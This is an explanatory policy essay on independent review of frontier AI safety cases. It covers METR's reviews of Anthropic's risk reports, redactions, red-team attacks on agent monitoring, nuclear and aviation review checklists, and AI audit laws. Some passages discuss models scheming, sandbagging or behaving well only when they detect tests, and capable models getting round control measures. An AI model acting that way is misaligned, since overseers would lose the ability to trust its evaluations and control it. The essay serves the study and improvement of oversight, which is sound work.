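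In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

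The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so it was strange to emphasise "less than two". The claim mattered because Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

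Five days after METR's review came out, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic didn't credit METR, and the review may not have affected the timing. Even so, this is the closest any of these reviews has come to a formal decision.

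### Redactions and vetoes

Outsiders can't check most of the November findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it matters more that nobody else can examine it.

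Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a better reason for redacting them than embarrassment, but readers still have to trust METR on the contents. A second reviewer with the same access would make readers less dependent on one organisation's judgement.

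Redactions had been much less important in the earlier report on Opus 4.6. It had only five, and METR said they had little influence on its conclusions. The more serious problem was that Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the only redaction during publication review led METR to reword one minor issue. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. In October 2026, Anthropic still had a veto over the review of the misalignment section. It had arranged that review before announcing new terms for independent evaluators.

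A veto can do harm even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who knows that a harsh finding might stay unpublished has some reason to soften it. If a company did veto a review, the public might never find out about it, and the published reviews would then look more favourable than the full set. METR reduced this risk in March by getting permission to say publicly that the review was under way.

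In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also includes a review by Claude, its own AI model, of the misalignment assessment. This review may well catch errors and costs little. But the assessment is about Claude models, so neither ONR nor the Military Aviation Authority would count the review as independent.

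### Testing the safeguards directly

Several of Anthropic's arguments depend on software that monitors what its AI agents do. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of this monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR's *Updates* described a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

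These exercises tested safeguards directly, which a desk review can't do, though they weren't reviews of safety cases. An argument that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model may look sound on paper, just as the Nimrod case looked sound to people who had never been inside the bay. Three weeks is short compared with the 11 weeks METR spent on acceleration. A reviewer with limited time might learn more by testing one important safeguard than by commenting on every paragraph about it.

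### Comparing the reviews

The METR figures in this table are elapsed time, so they aren't directly comparable with the person-months of the first review.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Time | Company's control over the text | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Public documents and a clarification of the main claim | About four person-months | Could comment on a draft | No known effect on a decision |
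| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions, one interview to check them | Ten weeks | Could check for confidential material | Anthropic revised the report |
| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Four weeks | Could redact or veto | Anthropic revised the report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Internal report only | "Relatively lightweight" | Could redact or veto, but did neither | None known |
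| METR, November 2026 | Private report, internal data, staff interviews | 11 weeks | Could redact | Anthropic later said it had met its threshold, without crediting METR |

Barrett and colleagues found an undefined claim, an unclear setting and an unsupported premise by reading carefully, without needing confidential documents. But identifying the mistaken answer about training pressure required asking the company for internal facts. A review that used both approaches would probably have found more than either did.

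The team that reviewed DeepMind's case was the most independent, since DeepMind neither chose it nor controlled what it published, but it also had the least influence. METR had more influence on the text of the reports, but Anthropic decided what METR could see and, in some cases, whether it could publish. A railway company that picks its own assessor has a similar advantage, though it normally can't suppress the assessor's report.

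Timing limited all of the reviews. The review of DeepMind's case appeared nearly a year after the case itself, which DeepMind had expected to hold for four months. The March 2026 review appeared after Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks, and METR said it would have been less confident without that experience. A reviewer who has to advise before a release won't have that evidence and will need a much stronger argument from the company.

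## Adapting review guidance to frontier AI

A reviewer who advises on a release needs to know what to ask for while the company can still change its plans. The draft guide below lists ten pitfalls from older industries, each with a check adapted to frontier AI. The AI examples are invented, though several resemble faults reviewers have already found.

| Pitfall | Check in nuclear or military aviation practice | How it could look in an AI safety case | Question, and evidence that would help settle it |
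|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined claim or context | The MAA ties each case to a stated configuration, use and environment | "The model can't cause severe harm in internal use" | How much harm is severe, and who will use the model for what? A threshold in deaths or dollars, and a list of permitted uses |
| Case written after the release decision | An ONR inspector can compare the date of the options study with the date of the purchase | The company announced the release on 10 May and finished the case on 28 May | What did the case change? Dated drafts, and a record of a delay, restriction or redesign |
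| Tested system differs from the one in use | ONR inspectors compare the case with the plant as built | The tests used the bare model, but customers get it with web access and memory | What differs? A list of the differences, and new tests with the customers' tools |
| Missing hazards | ONR inspectors work out what a case should cover before reading it | The case covers sabotage but not honest mistakes | How did you search for ways the model could cause harm? Records of the search, compared with the reviewer's own list |
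| Good-news tone | ONR expects a case to be as open about weaknesses as about strengths | Good results are "strong evidence" and bad ones are "artefacts" | Which result worried you most? The log of all test runs, including those the team threw out |
| Bulk text written by AI | ONR expects dutyholders to disclose and oversee their use of AI | 240 fluent pages that no employee has read from start to finish | Which parts did AI write, and who checked them? An unaided explanation from the person responsible, and a sample of references traced to their sources |
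| Safeguard that works only on paper | ONR inspectors look at the equipment directly | "Monitoring would catch misuse", but it covers a tenth of sessions | What does it miss? Results of planted attacks on the live system |
| Undated promise | ONR treats a fixable shortfall with no firm date as a symptom of a poor case | "We plan to extend monitoring" | Who will do it, by when, and what limits apply until then? The promises in the previous case, and what became of them |
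| Nobody owns the case | One named duty holder signs for the risk to life | Researchers wrote the case, and the executive who approves releases read a summary | Who can stop the release? An interview with that person, without the authors in the room |
| Case left on the shelf | The duty holder reviews the case every year and after major changes | The company updates the model in June and cites the case from March | What would make the case invalid? A written list of triggers, and the name of whoever watches for them |

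Answering most of these questions requires a record that should already exist, so a developer can't answer them just by writing more. The reviewer should also report which questions the developer didn't answer. Otherwise a developer that withholds its records could look better than one that hands over flawed records.

### An invented coding agent

Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that writes and runs software. Its safety case claims that the agent can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and that monitoring would catch anyone who tried to use it for one.

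The company finished the safety case 18 days after announcing the release. By then customers had signed contracts, so a delay would have cost much more than in April. The reviewer also learns that engineers have been running the agent on the company's own servers since March. For some risks, such as sabotage by the agent, the decision that mattered was to start running it internally, and nobody wrote a safety case for that. The reviewer should therefore ask when people first used the agent for real work, as well as when customers will get it.

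In the tests, the agent made one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks and succeeded at two. Customers can let it try as often as they like. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts independent, an attacker who let it try one task 100 times would have an 87% chance of success. If two of the tasks were easy and the rest impossible, extra attempts wouldn't help. The company can find out whether they help by rerunning the tests with the tools and the number of attempts that customers will have. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI already accept, under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that a risk assessment should take account of the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it.

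In its safety case, the company attributes both successes to a faulty test setup and concludes that the agent never succeeded. The reviewer asks how many of the failures came from the same setup and learns that 30 did. Excluding all 32 faulty runs leaves 68 failures and no successes, which is still compatible with a success rate of about 4%. The company may be right about the fault, but it applied the objection only to the results it disliked.

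An AI model drafted most of the safety case's 240 pages. Padding a safety case used to cost consultants' fees and now costs almost nothing, so reviewers should expect more of it. If 5% of the references don't support the sentences that cite them, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one bad reference, and would have to check about 60 for a 95% chance. Reviewers can use AI tools to search the text for contradictions, but preferably not the model that wrote it, which may miss its own mistakes. A regulator could also limit the main argument to 30 pages and send back anything longer.

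### What doesn't carry over

A British nuclear operator can spend about five years on one periodic safety review, while an AI company may change a model, its instructions or its tools within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests matching the type of review to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, carry out extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automatic monitoring for things that change quickly. Each finding would lapse once its stated conditions no longer held. For the coding agent, a reviewer might accept for a year the company's procedure for halting a release, but accept the hacking results only for the exact version tested.

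This is only a partial remedy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the obstacles to updating a whole case continuously, including the large volume of operating data, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically and the lack of common standards. For now, people have to decide which claims each change affects, and they'll sometimes get it wrong.

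*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, partly because rules based on a model's characteristics can go out of date quickly. Financial regulators often take this approach. It would give reviewers something more stable to examine, but a well-run company can still release a dangerous model, so someone has to review the models too.

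A second difference is that people understand much less about how an AI model works. An engineer can usually explain why a valve closes and calculate what would stop it. Nobody can explain most of a large model's behaviour that way, so developers rely heavily on tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that black-box tests alone can't justify a high-stakes release. A developer can rest more of the argument on things that people can inspect, such as which systems the agent can reach and who has to approve its actions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "control" argument, in which the model could cause harm but other measures stop it. A capable enough model might get round those measures. The guide should therefore let a reviewer conclude that nobody can currently establish the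 claim, however carefully the developer has worked.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Measuring a waste drum doesn't change whether it leaks, but a model being tested could behave unusually well or deliberately fail at a dangerous task, and more clean trials wouldn't reveal that. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, train a copy of the model on the dangerous task to see whether hidden ability appears, and compare test results with records of actual use.

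Reviewers should be just as suspicious of sudden improvements. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A reviewer would want to know whether the model had stopped scheming or had got better at spotting the tests. No test can yet rule out the second explanation, so the better a model is at recognising tests, the less its good behaviour should count as evidence.

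Frontier AI also has few agreed standards. Car makers and aircraft software developers can look up how much safety work a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI. A reviewer can ask the AI developer to write down its criteria before testing, and can judge independently how rigorous the work should be.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines severe harm as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It does not specify how unlikely such harm has to be. A nuclear inspector can compare a risk estimate with a level such as one in a million a year, but AI reviewers have no agreed figure of that kind.

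Developers also keep improving the abilities that some safety cases assume their models lack. Suppose a model scores 10 on a hacking test, a score of 40 is dangerous, and scores double every four months. Scores will reach 40 in eight months. If testing and review take three months and the safety case must then stay valid for four, the company has one month to spare. If scores instead double every three months, they will reach 40 in six months, a month before the case is due to expire.

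A safety case that argues a model lacks an ability will eventually fail if the company keeps succeeding at its research. A reviewer can ask for the forecast behind the case and for the test result that would end it early. The EU code requires companies to estimate when they'll have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The reviewer should also ask what argument will replace the current one and whether anyone has started developing the replacement.

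### A checklist of doubts about AI cases

Stephen Barrett, who led the review of DeepMind's case, had published a checklist with a different team in February 2025. It covers 19 kinds of defeater, with examples from an argument that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

| Group | Entries | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 4 | Does "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, mean the same thing throughout? |
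| Uncertainty about the future | 6 | Have you allowed for attackers who have undisclosed AI tools? |
| Incompleteness | 3 | Do the assumptions in your different safety cases fit together? |
| Cognitive biases | 6 | Have you looked for evidence against the safety claim? |

The entries on bias are probably the most useful addition to older lists of fallacies. In one example, a developer realises that it has chosen an unusually hard test of a dangerous ability, which the model was likely to fail, and switches to an easier one. A reviewer who knew only the score on the harder test would have had no reason to object.

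The checklist is mainly for developers, and its questions begin "Have you...?", so a hurried author can tick every box. A reviewer would do better to turn the questions into requests, for example by changing "Have you sought evidence against the claim?" to "Show the three strongest pieces of evidence against the claim." Some entries don't convert well. For example, a company can't prove that it has dealt with "black swan" events, because they are by definition very hard to foresee.

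Barrett and colleagues also recommend challenging a safety case in stages. The people who wrote the case first imagine that it has failed and ask why. Coworkers who weren't involved then look for flaws, followed by outsiders, and the writers revise the case after each stage. The paper compares this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. The comparison is helpful, but it makes current practice look better than it is, because a trial also has an independent judge, while in AI the company usually decides the outcome itself.

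Their attempt to put a number on confidence was less successful. If a claim depends on seven independent parts, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. Another example is the claim that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for its three parts, the claim has only a 43% chance of being true. A reviewer shouldn't take such figures too seriously, but they do show which part to examine first, in this case the one with a 60% probability.

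To make the inputs less subjective, the team had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model play different kinds of experts. On 100 general forecasting questions, this panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus's. Its estimates for the doubts included a 67% chance that developers have incentives not to shut a model down and a 19% chance that models would scheme. Ten repetitions produced similar answers, but these could still be wrong, because 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

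### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The experts would examine the whole company, including its computer security, how it makes safety decisions and its internal use of AI, such as an agent that engineers were already using in March.

The paper defines four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit can tell how much it proves. The first level matches the best current practice. The paper recommends that the leading companies soon move to the second, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

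These levels would be a useful addition to the draft guide. A reviewer who has seen only a summary of the test log and one who has searched the log could both write "no concerns", and readers could tell from the level which of them had checked the log itself.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some interest in the proposal being adopted. A larger problem is that auditors would judge companies partly against industry standards, many of which don't exist yet. Until they do, auditors will often have to rely on the company's own policy, and a company can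 comply fully with a weak policy.

### Whether AI cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that most AI safety cases justify a release by showing that developers tested a finished model and found nothing too alarming. Aerospace engineers test engines against bird strikes, but those tests are one part of a safety argument based on decisions made throughout the aircraft's design. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model, with a hazard log and a named person who accepts the remaining risk.

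AI researchers have some good replies. Unlike aircraft engineers, who know which design choices make a wing stronger, AI developers often can't predict what a training choice will do, so they have to rely more on tests. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions and said that others could adapt it to training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life, so "neglect" is partly a matter of degree.

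The criticism still seems mostly right. The mistake METR found in Anthropic's first risk report was about how Anthropic had trained its models, and further tests of the finished models might never have revealed it. If developers can't predict the effects of training, they have more reason to keep careful records of it.

Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks safety cases encourage bad thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Good cases do, but the Nimrod safety case also drew on a great deal of material, and Greenblatt worries about what happens to people's judgement once they have a conclusion to defend.

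The paper is less convincing on extreme risks. It notes that even a tiny chance of human extinction might count as an infinitely large risk, and suggests that ALARP eases the problem. But if the harm counts as infinite, no finite cost of reducing the risk can be grossly disproportionate. A developer would first have to put a limit on the harm, or society would have to set an absolute ceiling on its probability.

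A review guide could adopt the main point by asking different questions at each stage, as the MAA does.

| Stage | What the developer can still change | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data and training methods | Which dangerous abilities could you avoid creating? |
| Before internal use | The model's access to company systems | What could it damage here, and who would notice? |
| Before release | Safeguards, customers and the date | Does the case cover the version that customers will get? |
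| In use | Limits, monitoring and withdrawal | Which incidents have contradicted the case? |
| Retirement | Access to old copies | Who can still run the model? |

### Whether any law requires an argument

A guide like this is most useful if developers have to produce an argument for someone to review, which few current rules require.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check | Must the developer argue that the risk is acceptable? |
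|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with six companies | External auditor or evaluator | No |
| Illinois | Audits start in 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | No |
| California | In force | No audit | No |
| New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | No audit | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | The EU's AI Office receives reports | Largely yes |

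Under the accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and oversight by a board committee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies will develop standards together, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing.

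On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. In the meantime, they could ask the companies the draft guide's questions, although the accord doesn't require the companies to answer.

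Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor can see unredacted documents, and the fee can't depend on the result. These are good protections, though the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract. The developer then publishes a redacted report, and the state also receives a redacted copy.

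The audit covers compliance with the safety-framework section of the Illinois General Assembly's Act. That section requires the developer to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and to follow that description, but not to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The audit could therefore be much like the compliance audits that Major Holden criticised on the railways. An annual audit also reviews releases after they have happened.

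An ambitious auditor could still do more than work through a checklist. The report must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. This requirement would justify asking who can stop a release, when they last stopped one, and what they had read before approving the latest model.

People disagree about whether enough capable auditors exist. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial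 intelligence accountability bill*. Both sides may be right, since an accounting firm can check signatures and dates long before it can judge a test of hacking ability. TechNet's objection is also a fair argument for publishing a guide before 2028.

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments before releasing a model and report serious incidents, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's law has similar requirements. Neither state requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Outsiders could apply parts of the guide to the published documents, but would have no right to see the test log.

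The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case. A company that signs it must justify its criteria for acceptable risk and complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the risk again. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, which must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. That explanation is an argument for safety, although the code doesn't use the term "safety case". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

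### Who could write the guide

The AI Office seems best placed to issue a guide now, because it receives the arguments and has a legal role in judging them. ONR was in much the same position when it wrote guidance for its own inspectors. The main constraint is staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, so finishing a similar review in two weeks would take roughly eight people working full time, not counting any second round of questions.

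Britain is a natural place to write a review guide because it has experienced nuclear and aviation reviewers and a well-regarded AI Security Institute. But AI companies submit models to the institute voluntarily. Anthropic didn't submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. A parliamentary committee wants to put the institute on a statutory footing. Without that, the institute might have nothing to review, even if it publishes a good guide.

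In November 2026, Australia announced plans for a frontier AI regulator and mandatory independent evaluations (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). It hasn't published draft legislation, so it could still require developers to submit a safety argument. It could also adopt its offshore regulator's limit on requests for missing information.

Several US bills would require audits or evaluations before release, but none has become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models and would have to report any imminent danger in the specified categories within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those evaluators would clearly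 have a use for a review guide. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so its effect on Illinois's audits would depend on the final wording.

It would be safer for an independent body to choose the guide's questions, with technical advice from the companies that signed the White House accord, than for those companies to write the guide themselves. Although the companies know the technology best, they would be writing the questions for auditors they hire and pay. They might reasonably leave out a question that would expose trade secrets, but they could just as easily leave out one that would delay a release. The independent body would also publish the questions and revise them whenever an incident reveals a fault that reviewers missed.
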